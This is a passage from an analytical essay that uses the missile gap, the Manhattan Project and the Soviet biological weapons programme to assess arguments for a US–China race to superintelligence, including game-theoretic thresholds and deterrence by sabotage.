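The bluff worked partly because earlier Soviet claims had been true. In 1957 American analysts had noted that such announcements generally reflected real performance, and the Sputniks soon supported the claim about the ICBM. In June 1959 a CIA paper accepted Khrushchev's claim of mass production as fact. According to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, the agencies in 1960 had not established a production rate or identified an operational unit, but they thought the successful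 tests made his claims more credible.

### Corona and the estimate of September 1961

To show that there was no large Soviet missile force, the United States had to photograph most of the places where one could be. U-2 flights had covered only part of the Soviet Union, and they ended on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a plane on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. Corona, a secret CIA satellite that returned its film to Earth in a capsule, first succeeded that August on its fourteenth attempt. According to Bird and Bird, that mission produced more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights.

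The first pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's and didn't settle the matter. The first view of an ICBM site came only from a mission launched in December 1960. Meanwhile, analysts were learning about the missiles themselves. In October 1960 a new rocket exploded at Tyuratam, and reports of hundreds of dead and injured gradually reached the West. By the following spring, test flights had confirmed that the Soviets were developing two new ICBMs. *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (Office of the Historian, 1961) reports 39 launch operations at Tyuratam between January and 17 September 1961, with many more failures than in any earlier period. These failures made a large force of the new missiles unlikely in the near future.

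Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax and the ICBM programme practically non-existent. He also warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. His word alone wasn't enough to overturn the estimate, and in June the majority still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 launchers.

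Clearer satellite pictures in June and July showed what an ICBM complex looked like in the field. Analysts could then look for the same layout elsewhere, and many suspected sites turned out not to be missile bases. In a memorandum of 6 September, published by the Office of the Historian, the CIA's General Charles Cabell wrote that the June figure was probably too high. The Hyland panel met again and concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 working launch pads.

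On 21 September the agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers and predicted no marked increase for some months. They believed they now had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets were most likely to deploy ICBMs, so failing to find launchers was now stronger evidence that the force was small. A force of 200 launchers, at eight to a complex, would fill 25 complexes, and analysts who could see half the likely area should have found about a dozen. They had found five confirmed or possible complexes, some of them unfinished, including two in places nobody had suspected.

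The agencies also found that Soviet missile strength lay in medium-range missiles. They estimated that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for these, most of them aimed at Europe. The new evidence left this estimate essentially unchanged from June, even as it lowered others. The Air Force still dissented on ICBMs, claiming the Soviets had about 50 launchers.

Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had been a leading promoter of the missile gap, published the main finding in the *Washington Post*.

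### How much of the buildup did the error cause?

Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* argues that American experts who believed in the gap pushed for a sprint to build ICBMs that deterrence did not require, and so hastened the arrival of weapons that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. The article cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, who recalled that the 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs, against about 40 American ones. The estimate was actually 10 to 25 launchers, and the figure of four was established later, but the United States was ahead by either figure.

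The error can't explain why the United States built ICBMs, because it was already developing Atlas before the Soviet test. It fielded the first one in September 1959. Bird and Bird link the 1957 launches to new or faster funding for about a dozen American strategic weapons programmes. The Soviet successes were real, so an accurate forecast would not have prevented all of this spending. Some of it also corrected a real weakness. American bombers were concentrated on a few known bases, which made them a tempting target, so the services began to disperse them and to put missiles in protected silos and submarines.

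The error has more to do with the size and speed of the buildup, but even here the timing does not fit a simple causal claim well. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap. In March Kennedy nonetheless asked Congress for more missile submarines and for the capacity to build the new Minuteman ICBM faster. After the September estimate, the buildup continued until the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 missile submarines. If a belief that the Soviets were ahead had been the main cause, the administration should have cut back when it learned the truth.

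Domestic politics was one reason the American missile buildup continued after officials had stopped believing in the gap. Kennedy had campaigned on American weakness, and the Air Force wanted far more than 1,000 Minutemen. In *Politics and Force Levels* (1980), the Australian scholar Desmond Ball explained the final figure of 1,000 largely by bargaining among the White House, the Pentagon, the services and Congress. The false gap had helped create the expectations behind that bargaining, so it could still influence the buildup.

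Another reason for the size of the American arsenal was fear of what the Soviets might do next. In September 1961 U.S. intelligence agencies still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable, and that from about 1963 they could add 100 or even 150 a year. McNamara said in a 1967 speech in San Francisco that the administration had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build on that scale but had to prepare for the "worst plausible case". With more accurate information about Soviet plans, he said, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

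This is an unusually direct statement of what a government would have done had it known the truth. It is still a recollection, and by 1967 McNamara was warning against another round of the arms race, which gave him a reason to describe the last round as a mistake. In the estimate he had in 1961, the agencies wrote that a Soviet programme of 100 or more launchers a year would need major construction within the next year, and that they expected to detect it. Instead of building in advance, the administration could have made part of its own programme depend on whether that construction appeared.

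The false belief that the Soviets were already ahead therefore explains the alarm of 1957 to 1960 and some of the pressure that Kennedy inherited. It doesn't directly explain the missiles ordered after September 1961. Domestic bargaining and a worst-case estimate of future Soviet strength probably mattered more for those orders, though the surviving evidence isn't enough to determine precisely how much each contributed.

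### When the forecasts were too low

Wohlstetter later attacked the idea that American analysts always exaggerated. In *Foreign Policy* in 1974, he compared the numbers of missiles and bombers the Soviets deployed with the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress during the 1960s. Most of the forecasts were too low, often even at the top of their range.

The declassified documents support him on ICBMs. In *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963), published by the Office of the Historian, the agencies saw no evidence that the Soviets were trying to match the United States in numbers of intercontinental weapons. Another estimate published by the Office put the Soviet force at 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964 and forecast 250 to 350 a year later. The United States stopped at 1,054, but by October 1972 the Soviets had about 1,527, according to an intelligence paper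 posted by The Black Vault, a private archive of government documents.

These figures show that governments do not always overestimate their rivals. They also weaken the claim that McNamara's worst case was fanciful, though the Soviet surge came later than he had feared. But the Soviets may have built so many missiles partly because the Americans had. The agencies warned in 1963 that Moscow was far from willing to accept inferiority. If the American buildup changed Soviet plans, analysts could have understood those plans correctly in 1963 and still been badly wrong about 1972.

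Wohlstetter's comparison also began after the missile gap and covered only some weapons. The 1963 estimate that did not predict the growth in ICBMs suggested that missile defences might be the largest new Soviet military programme of the next few years. In the end the Soviets deployed only a small system around Moscow.

His articles helped critics of the CIA win an unusual experiment. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, gave panels of outside experts the same secret evidence that its analysts were using for that year's estimate. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, was called Team B. It argued that analysts had concentrated on counting weapons, had assumed that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and had therefore missed a Soviet drive for superiority. The criticism had some basis, since the agencies had underestimated the missile buildup of the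 late 1960s. But the Pipes panel consisted largely of people already known for a darker view of Soviet aims, so the exercise tested only whether the official estimate was too optimistic.

Later evidence went against most of Team B's specific claims. Team B suggested that the Soviets might have 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that number. It found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a system for detecting submarines without using sound, but suggested that they might have done so anyway. Garthoff, who had access to the declassified record, judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate proved wrong. In 1989 an internal review found that every major estimate by the CIA's own analysts from 1974 to 1986 had also overstated how fast the Soviets would modernise their strategic forces.

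## The feared German atomic bomb and the argument for planning on the worst case

During the Second World War, British and American scientists feared that Germany would build the first atomic bomb and win the war with it. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb project in 1942, but to the people who feared a German bomb, even a small chance of Hitler holding the only one seemed reason enough to build one first. Some people now argue in the same way that the United States should race China to superintelligence.

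### What the Allies feared and what they found

The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. Experiments by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany in December 1938 had led to the discovery of nuclear fission, as The New York Review of Books recounts. The Allies knew that German physicists had started research on uranium two years before the Americans, according to HistoryNet. They also knew that the Germans had quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, an ingredient for a uranium reactor, after Allied raids damaged it. The Nobel laureate Werner Heisenberg was working on the German programme.

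In August 1939 Albert Einstein and Leo Szilárd wrote to President Roosevelt to press for an American programme, and Roosevelt approved one in October 1941. In its peak year, the Manhattan Project cost about 0.4% of American GDP.

By then the Germans had decided not to build a bomb. Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, dates the decision to June 1942 and gives three reasons. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Other arms production needed the raw materials and workers. And Heisenberg could not guarantee that a fission explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere. Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says only that by the end of 1942 the Germans had judged a bomb unlikely to succeed, but that they continued their research. The continued research made the Allies' task harder, because someone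 who learned of German reactor experiments could not tell what they were for.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos into Europe to find out how close the Germans were to a bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Italian physicists, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, told the mission that a German bomb would probably take at least a decade. They had done no atomic research for the Germans, so this was an informed guess. Better evidence came in November 1944, eight months before the first American test, when the team reached the university at Strasbourg. The Nazis had installed several leading scientists there. The captured scientists wouldn't talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the head of the mission, found their papers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later verdict that the papers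 were irrefutable proof that Germany had no atomic weapons and lagged far behind in reactor research.

The German physicists had made the opposite mistake about the Allies. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes how ten of them, interned in an English manor house, were astounded to learn of the bombing of Hiroshima because they had believed they were far ahead. Because both sides thought Germany was in the lead, the Allies hurried and the Germans saw no need to.

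### Why the work went on

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, had wanted a bomb only to deter Hitler from using one, according to the introduction to his *Rotblat Account*. Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009) quotes him as saying that he came to doubt whether he should be there but kept working because he could not be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up long before, and he resigned. Daniel Ellsberg, quoted by Belfield, writes that no other scientist did the same, and that a threat of deportation kept Rotblat from telling his colleagues why he had left.

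According to CERN Courier, few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should continue working on the bomb, although Germany was close to defeat and they knew that Japan lacked the resources to make one. The United States was still at war with Japan, and the weapon was nearly ready. Many of the scientists had also begun to fear a postwar nuclear arms race.

Rotblat and the US government both learned that Germany wasn't building a bomb. Rotblat preferred a world in which neither side had one, so he stopped work. The government carried on, which suggests that by 1944 it wanted the bomb whatever Germany did. If so, in terms of the games described earlier, racing alone had become worth more to it than joint restraint (T > R), and better intelligence about Germany could no longer have stopped the project. The momentum of a huge programme may also have kept the work going, and the evidence here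 can't separate that from the government's desire for the bomb.

### A mistaken race, or insurance?

Belfield argues that the Manhattan Project was a race against Germany, which was not racing to build a bomb. He thinks the project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, and that the Soviet Union caught up within four years only because its spies learned so much from it. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, he suggests, the world would have had a better chance of controlling it. This is speculative, because the United States and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to seek a bomb once the Cold War began, and either might have started a crash programme in the late 1940s.

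The project can also be seen as sound insurance, which is not wasted just because the disaster never happens. One reader who replied to Belfield's essay called its argument hindsight, because a murderous regime might have got the bomb first and the Allies had to weigh that possibility. Belfield largely agrees about the project's beginning, and says that the scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" to join.

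I find the insurance argument convincing for 1941, when Germany had not yet decided whether to build a bomb, but not for the end of 1944, when the Allies had good evidence that the danger had passed. Between those dates they were guarding against a programme that no longer existed. Earlier intelligence would have been very valuable to anyone who, like Rotblat, was ready to act on it.

Insurance also has to cost much less than the loss it covers. The Manhattan Project easily met that condition financially, but it is much less clear whether a race to superintelligence would meet it.

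### The argument applied to superintelligence

The case for racing to superintelligence runs roughly as follows:

1. Some state could build a superintelligence fairly soon.
2. The first state to control one would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to let it overcome every rival, lastingly.
3. Coming second would therefore be ruinous, and the loser could never recover.
4. There is some chance that the rival is ahead, or that it will build a superintelligence while others hold back.
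5. Since the loss would be total and permanent, even a small chance justifies racing.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) attributes assumptions much like the first four to advocates of racing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive domain.) The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, reports a journalist's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to use AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

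Advocates argue that a small lead could become decisive if AI systems can do most of the work of AI research. The leading country's systems could design better successors, which would design better ones still, and a lead of months could grow very quickly. Katzke and Futerman add two conditions. Military capability has to jump suddenly, because if it rose gradually, rivals could keep up or intervene in time. The leader also has to be able to defeat its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

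The argument's weak point is the move from the fourth step to the fifth. The size of a possible loss justifies racing only if racing makes that loss less likely and doesn't cause another just as bad.

### What the threshold depends on

The trust threshold introduced earlier, (P−S) / ((P−S) + (R−T)), shows this. The table changes the stakes but keeps the value of joint restraint at R = 10.

| Assumption | T (race alone) | P (both race) | S (left behind) | Trust threshold |
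|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original illustration | 8 | 4 | −10 | 0.875 |
| Being second is ruinous | 8 | 4 | −100 | 0.981 |
| A race is dangerous to everyone | 8 | −8 | −10 | 0.5 |
| Being second is ruinous and a race is dangerous | 8 | −8 | −100 | 0.979 |
| A race is almost as ruinous as being second | 8 | −98 | −100 | 0.5 |
| Building alone is dangerous too | −40 | −80 | −100 | 0.286 |

If being second means a loss of 100, a state should race if it thinks there is more than a 1.9% chance that its rival will. When the state is 97% confident that its rival will hold back, restraint is worth 6.7 on average and racing 7.9. No intelligence agency can reliably tell 97% confidence from 99%, so under these assumptions a state would have to race almost regardless of the evidence.

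If a race is dangerous to everyone and being second is no worse than in the original illustration, the threshold drops to 0.5. A state that is only 60% confident that its rival will hold back then does better by holding back too, because restraint is worth 2 and racing is worth 1.6.

The danger of the race has to be large relative to the harm of coming second, though. When P is −8 and S is −100, the threshold is still 0.979, because racing saves a state from most of the loss. Katzke and Futerman write that a state needs less confidence in its rival as the gap in value between joint restraint and a joint race widens, so that verification "could be far from perfect". This is true if the other payoffs stay the same, but here the gap has grown from 6 in the original illustration to 18, and the threshold has gone up.

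The hawkish numbers are also inconsistent. If coming second has a payoff of −100 and both states race, one of them will come second, so the average payoff from a joint race can't be 4. If each has an even chance of winning and the winner gets 8, P is −46. That lowers the threshold only to 0.964, because an even chance of coming second is still much better than the certainty of it.

A simpler version compares two probabilities. Suppose that a state will win if it builds superintelligence first, but has a probability L of losing control of it. Suppose also that a rival's superintelligence would be exactly as bad as losing control, and that the state gains nothing else from building. The state should then build if the chance that its rival will build exceeds L, so the threshold is 1 − L. Katzke and Futerman use this reasoning in the example described earlier, where a state that sees a 10% risk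 in building and a 20% risk in waiting decides to build. They oppose racing, but the example has a threshold of 0.9, far above the one ninth that their payoff table implies. Their case against racing therefore holds only if the total danger of building, from every source, is well above 10%.

### What else racing could cause

Katzke and Futerman argue that it is. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, but argue that its builder would also be more likely to lose control of it, which would be ruinous, as noted earlier. To produce a decisive lead, capabilities would have to improve so fast that researchers would have little time to adapt their methods of control. They add that even if an American project were meant to defend democracy, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions too and end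 democracy there.

A frightened rival might also start a war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but the data centres and supply chains it would need are so large that they are hard to hide. China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

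I think they give too little weight to a fourth possibility, that a rival may understand the danger and still not attack because it fears retaliation. The United States did not bomb the Soviet Union as it built its nuclear arsenal.

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that for deterrence, how close anyone really is to AGI matters less than how close leaders think they are and what they expect to happen when it arrives. A government could start a war over a decisive advantage that was never technically possible. Mueller also warns against assuming that China's leaders think this way. They might be content to let the Americans go first, then copy the results and put them to better use.

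Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI in which nobody knows how capable anyone's systems are, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, replies in effect that speed makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's proposal also requires an open race, but competing states have strong reasons for secrecy.

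Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Tests for dangerous behaviour also lose much of their value if the race keeps a company or government from stopping when a system fails one. Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need their help as well. That is a reason to build such systems eventually, but it doesn't show that building them quickly leaves more time to study them.

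### Does racing make the rival race?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma that they think advocates of racing have in mind, with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for being left behind. They lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the lead might not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the one that is better whatever the rival does.

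This is true only in the narrowest sense. With the new payoffs, racing is exactly as good as restraint if the rival shows restraint, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint should therefore still race. Readers are asked to rely on the order of the payoffs rather than the exact numbers, but the order alone produces this result.

Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a state's choice changes what its rival does. Suppose the rival will restrain itself with a probability of 0.8 if the state visibly holds back, but only 0.2 if the state races. With their payoffs, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 1.4. If the probabilities are instead 0.6 and 0.5, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 2. So restraint is the better choice if the rival responds strongly, which it can do only if it can see that the state is holding back.

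They thought in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved freely between leading companies and countries. On that view, an American sprint might prompt the Chinese project it was meant to beat. But they take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They note that human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If so, a joint race could be worse than being left behind (P < S), and a state that prefers joint restraint should hold back even if it knows its rival is racing.

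### Would any lead be decisive?

Even if superintelligence is possible, the loser of the race might not be ruined. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that very advanced AI might be decisive against today's AI but not against AI that is only slightly behind. The leader would then need a large lead, and rivals can shrink a lead by stealing a model or training their own systems on its outputs.

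The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that even a large lead would let one nuclear power conquer another. To do so safely, the attacker would have to destroy or block nearly all of the victim's nuclear weapons in a single operation it could never test in advance. The victim could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, and choose its moves at random, and could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities if missile defences became very good. Fearon concedes that AI might weaken nuclear deterrence enough to set off another arms race, which would be dangerous in itself.

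Mateusz points out that military superiority doesn't guarantee control. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but failed to impose the governments it wanted. He adds that if a state races for a decisive advantage that turns out not to exist, both sides could end up more hostile and with far more dangerous weapons, while neither could dominate the other.

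These doubts weaken the argument for racing but don't defeat it. If being second costs 10 instead of 100, the threshold returns to 0.875, which is still high. A lead that isn't decisive is also worth less to the country that holds it, so T should fall too. With T at 4, the threshold is 0.7. And a country that falls behind can suffer badly without being conquered, for example through cyberattacks or lost economic power.

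### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose an alternative to racing and to relying on trust. They argue that great powers will not let a rival build superintelligence alone, and will stop the attempt with cyberattacks or, if necessary, strikes on data centres and power supplies. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from trying. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

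If it worked, it would change the game's payoffs. A state could halt a rival's secret project, so being left behind would be less ruinous, and if a state raced alone, its rival would probably wreck its project. If the payoff for being left behind (S) rises from −100 to −20 and the payoff for racing alone (T) falls from 8 to 0, with P still at 4, the threshold drops from 0.981 to about 0.71.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims, assuming that the United States leads and China is the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The three multiply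 to about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but even someone sympathetic to the idea might hesitate to rely on it at those odds.

For this kind of deterrence to work, each side has to know a lot about the other. China would have to notice an American project before it reached superintelligence, and foresee what the result could do. Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that today's methods can lead to superintelligence, so the country might see the computers and miss their significance. The United States would have to believe that China would act, and would need some idea of what would provoke it. There is no obvious line to draw, because computing power and automated research can grow gradually. Delaney replies that an unclear line can still deter, as with Russian aircraft that approach NATO airspace, and that a campaign that began with minor sabotage would show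 where the line was.

For sabotage to deter, both sides must also remain vulnerable to it. Delaney says supporters of the idea should build data centres far from cities and military bases, and not pursue the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can look in and, if necessary, interfere. But a rival that can look in may also be able to steal the model.

Threatened sabotage reduces the need to trust a rival's promises, but it makes errors about the rival's projects far more dangerous. A state that wrongly concludes its rival is cheating might attack, whereas it might simply leave an ordinary restraint agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a government that wrongly believes its rival is training its most advanced system at a particular data centre, and considers firing missiles at the site. They also expect the arrangement to be temporary, because better algorithms and ways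 of spreading training across many sites would eventually make large data centres unnecessary.

### Three meanings of planning for the worst

People who say that a government should plan for the worst may have any of three rules in mind.

Expected-value reasoning, the method behind the thresholds above, weighs each outcome by its probability. It supports racing if being left behind is much worse than a joint race, racing alone is only slightly worse than joint restraint, and the rival is not almost certain to hold back. But the answer depends heavily on how bad the worst outcome is. With S at −10,000 and the other payoffs as in the original illustration, a state would need to be 99.98% confident that its rival would hold back before choosing restraint. A hawk can always justify racing by assuming that defeat would be worse, and an opponent can justify restraint by assuming the same about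 loss of control. If both outcomes are equally catastrophic and outweigh everything else, only their probabilities matter.

Under the maximin rule, a government ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule favours racing in every row of the table, including the last one, where expected value favours restraint even if the rival is more likely than not to race, but only because P is an average over all the ways a joint race could end. If those endings are considered separately, the worst outcome of racing is that an uncontrolled AI system kills everyone. Restraint has the same worst outcome, because the rival might build that system, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either option. It favours racing only if the government compares the worst result of restraint with the average result of racing, or assumes that it could never lose control of its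 own system.

A precautionary rule calls for action against serious and irreversible harm before there is proof that it will occur. The rule supports racing if the harm is a rival's victory and racing is a reasonably safe way to prevent it, but it supports restraint if the harm is the technology itself. The physicist Arthur Compton saw the technology as the greater harm when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking "the final curtain on mankind".

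Fearon writes that if there is no limit on what people may imagine AI doing, and any power that physics allows is treated as a threat as a precaution, the only rational policy is to destroy all work on advanced AI everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers.

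## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the belief that the other side was cheating

Unlike the governments in the bomber, missile and atomic bomb cases, the Soviet Union had promised to hold back. In 1972 it signed a treaty banning biological weapons, and then secretly ran the world's largest programme to make them. Soviet scientists later recalled hearing from the KGB that the Americans were cheating too. The Americans had stopped, but two of their agencies had worked to convince Moscow that they hadn't.

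### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, after his government concluded that the weapons lacked military usefulness. The United States destroyed its stocks in front of reporters and began converting its laboratories to cancer research. Britain, which had already given up its own biological weapons, proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed this until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site inspection from the British draft. The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in April 1972, forbids its members to develop, make or keep biological weapons, but gives inspectors no right to check compliance.

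The Soviet programme dated from 1928. At the end of 1971, a little over three months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision between 1969 and 1971. On either dating, Soviet leaders signed the treaty after deciding to do what it forbade, rather than signing in good faith and later losing confidence in it.

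The new programme used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses deadlier, hardier or resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did much of the work. By Leitenberg's count, the programme had 40 to 50 facilities, and by 1990 it had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. Seven or eight plants could start making agents within a year of an order, with a combined capacity of thousands of tons.

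### Did Soviet officials think the Americans had stopped?

Russia still keeps the records of the decision secret. For their 2012 history of the programme, Leitenberg and Zilinskas learned far more from interviews with former Soviet scientists and others than from declassified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Most of what is known about Soviet beliefs around 1971 therefore comes from people's recollections.

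The scientists from secret laboratories all remembered briefings at which KGB officers told them that the United States was working on offensive weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some thought this a crude appeal to patriotism. The KGB never showed the Biopreparat staff any evidence, according to Leitenberg's slides for a talk on the book (published by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, in 2013). People who worked on illegal weapons have an obvious reason to remember being told that the other side was doing it. Still, their accounts agree, which makes them good evidence of what the KGB told its scientists, though much weaker evidence of what the KGB believed.

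Zilinskas thinks the heads of the KGB and of the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, must have known from raw reports that the American programme was over. He has no document that proves this, but infers it from their access. He also points out that the GRU often gave the General Staff vastly exaggerated figures on American strength, which helped the military win money for weapons. Officers and officials further down, who saw only the finished reports, could have believed them.

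The Soviets explained the lack of evidence for an American programme by saying that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies. Soviet intelligence never found such a site between 1971 and 1992, but a programme that might be in any university is very hard to rule out.

In August 1972 the Americans let the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, tour former weapons laboratories that were to become cancer institutes. He complained that the visit was superficial. The conversion had hardly begun, so he saw a building much as the army had left it. A reporter for *Science* wondered whether the Russians suspected that the research was continuing. Perhaps they did, but the Central Committee had approved the expansion before the tour, so the tour can't have been a reason for it.

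A few documents are relevant, though none dates from the decision itself. The former CIA analyst Garthoff described the earliest, a joint decree of the Central Committee and the Council of Ministers from August 1967. It reviewed the evidence for a large American chemical and biological programme and called for corresponding Soviet preparations. Garthoff couldn't obtain the decree and found only a reference to it in an index of closed files. The decree suggests that Soviet planners were responding to the American programme, but they were right about that programme, which was real in 1967.

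The other documents are Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, which historians have had since 2006. In May 1990 Lev Zaikov, the party secretary for the defence industry, described the Soviet programme to Mikhail Gorbachev in a three-page memorandum and added that the United States had one as well. When Western leaders confronted Gorbachev, he denied that the Soviet Union had any biological weapons and said he had heard that their countries did. Zaikov's memorandum contained other falsehoods, according to CISSM's slides, and he was defending a programme he helped to oversee. The memorandum shows that the claim about the Americans had reached the top of the Soviet government by 1990, but not that Zaikov believed it or that anyone had believed it in 1971.

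### The American deception

American disinformation may have encouraged Soviet officials to distrust Nixon's announcement. From about 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) identifies one of the channels as Dmitri Polyakov, a GRU officer who secretly worked for the Americans. At first the aim was to mislead the Soviets about which agents the United States was developing. After Nixon gave up the offensive biological programme in November 1969, the messages also falsely claimed that the United States was continuing one in secret.

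Other parts of the US government didn't know about the operation. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and it ended by the middle of that year. Nobody has established how it ended, or whether the Americans sent a last message to correct the earlier ones. If they didn't, anyone in Moscow who had believed the story had no particular reason to stop believing it.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas have made both stronger and weaker claims about the deception's effect. Their book suggests that it "may have led to" the huge expansion of the Soviet anthrax programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In FAS's summary, the deception may have reinforced a belief that the Soviets already held. In his 2014 testimony to Congress, Leitenberg concluded that it had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. These claims can all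 be true if the deception influenced how much anthrax the Soviets made but not whether they would cheat.

Leitenberg's 2014 conclusion rests mostly on an absence of evidence. The Central Committee papers never mention the American messages, and none of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of them. But the papers begin some fifteen years after the decision, and few people in any government learn which agent supplied a particular report. The timing also allows for an effect, because the false messages arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, while the decision was taking shape. The deception could have had an effect without leaving any trace in the evidence he had, though there is no positive evidence that it did.

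It was a bad idea in either case. The United States had given up biological weapons, but its own agencies were telling the Soviet Union that it still had them, and the Soviet Union was the country it most needed to convince otherwise.

### Scientists, generals and a treaty nobody could enforce

The expansion also had causes that did not depend on a false belief about the Americans. One was that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West by 1970, after Stalin and then Khrushchev had spent decades backing the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious young biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

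The remark may be apocryphal, and the evidence for Ovchinnikov's decisive step is also second-hand. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Leningrad weapons institute who later defected, said that Ovchinnikov sent the Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 urging it to use the new biology for weapons. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum and knew of it from friends in the Academy of Sciences. But former weapons scientists nearly all named Ovchinnikov as the man who had won over the party and the military.

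Military demand is harder to judge. The General Staff thought the United States was ahead in nuclear arms, and biological weapons offered a way to attack the survivors of a nuclear war. Many of the scientists thought the target was China, whose troops had clashed with Soviet forces on the border in 1969 and whose population was much larger than the Soviet Union's. But the Biopreparat scientist Igor Domaradskij recalled that in the late 1960s the military command had considered closing the old programme because it achieved so little. According to CISSM's slides, the Defence Ministry was not enthusiastic about the new programme either and partly carried on with its old methods. The strongest demand seems to have come from one general, Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme and needed a reason to keep it going. Leitenberg and Zilinskas never found out what the military planned to do with the weapons.

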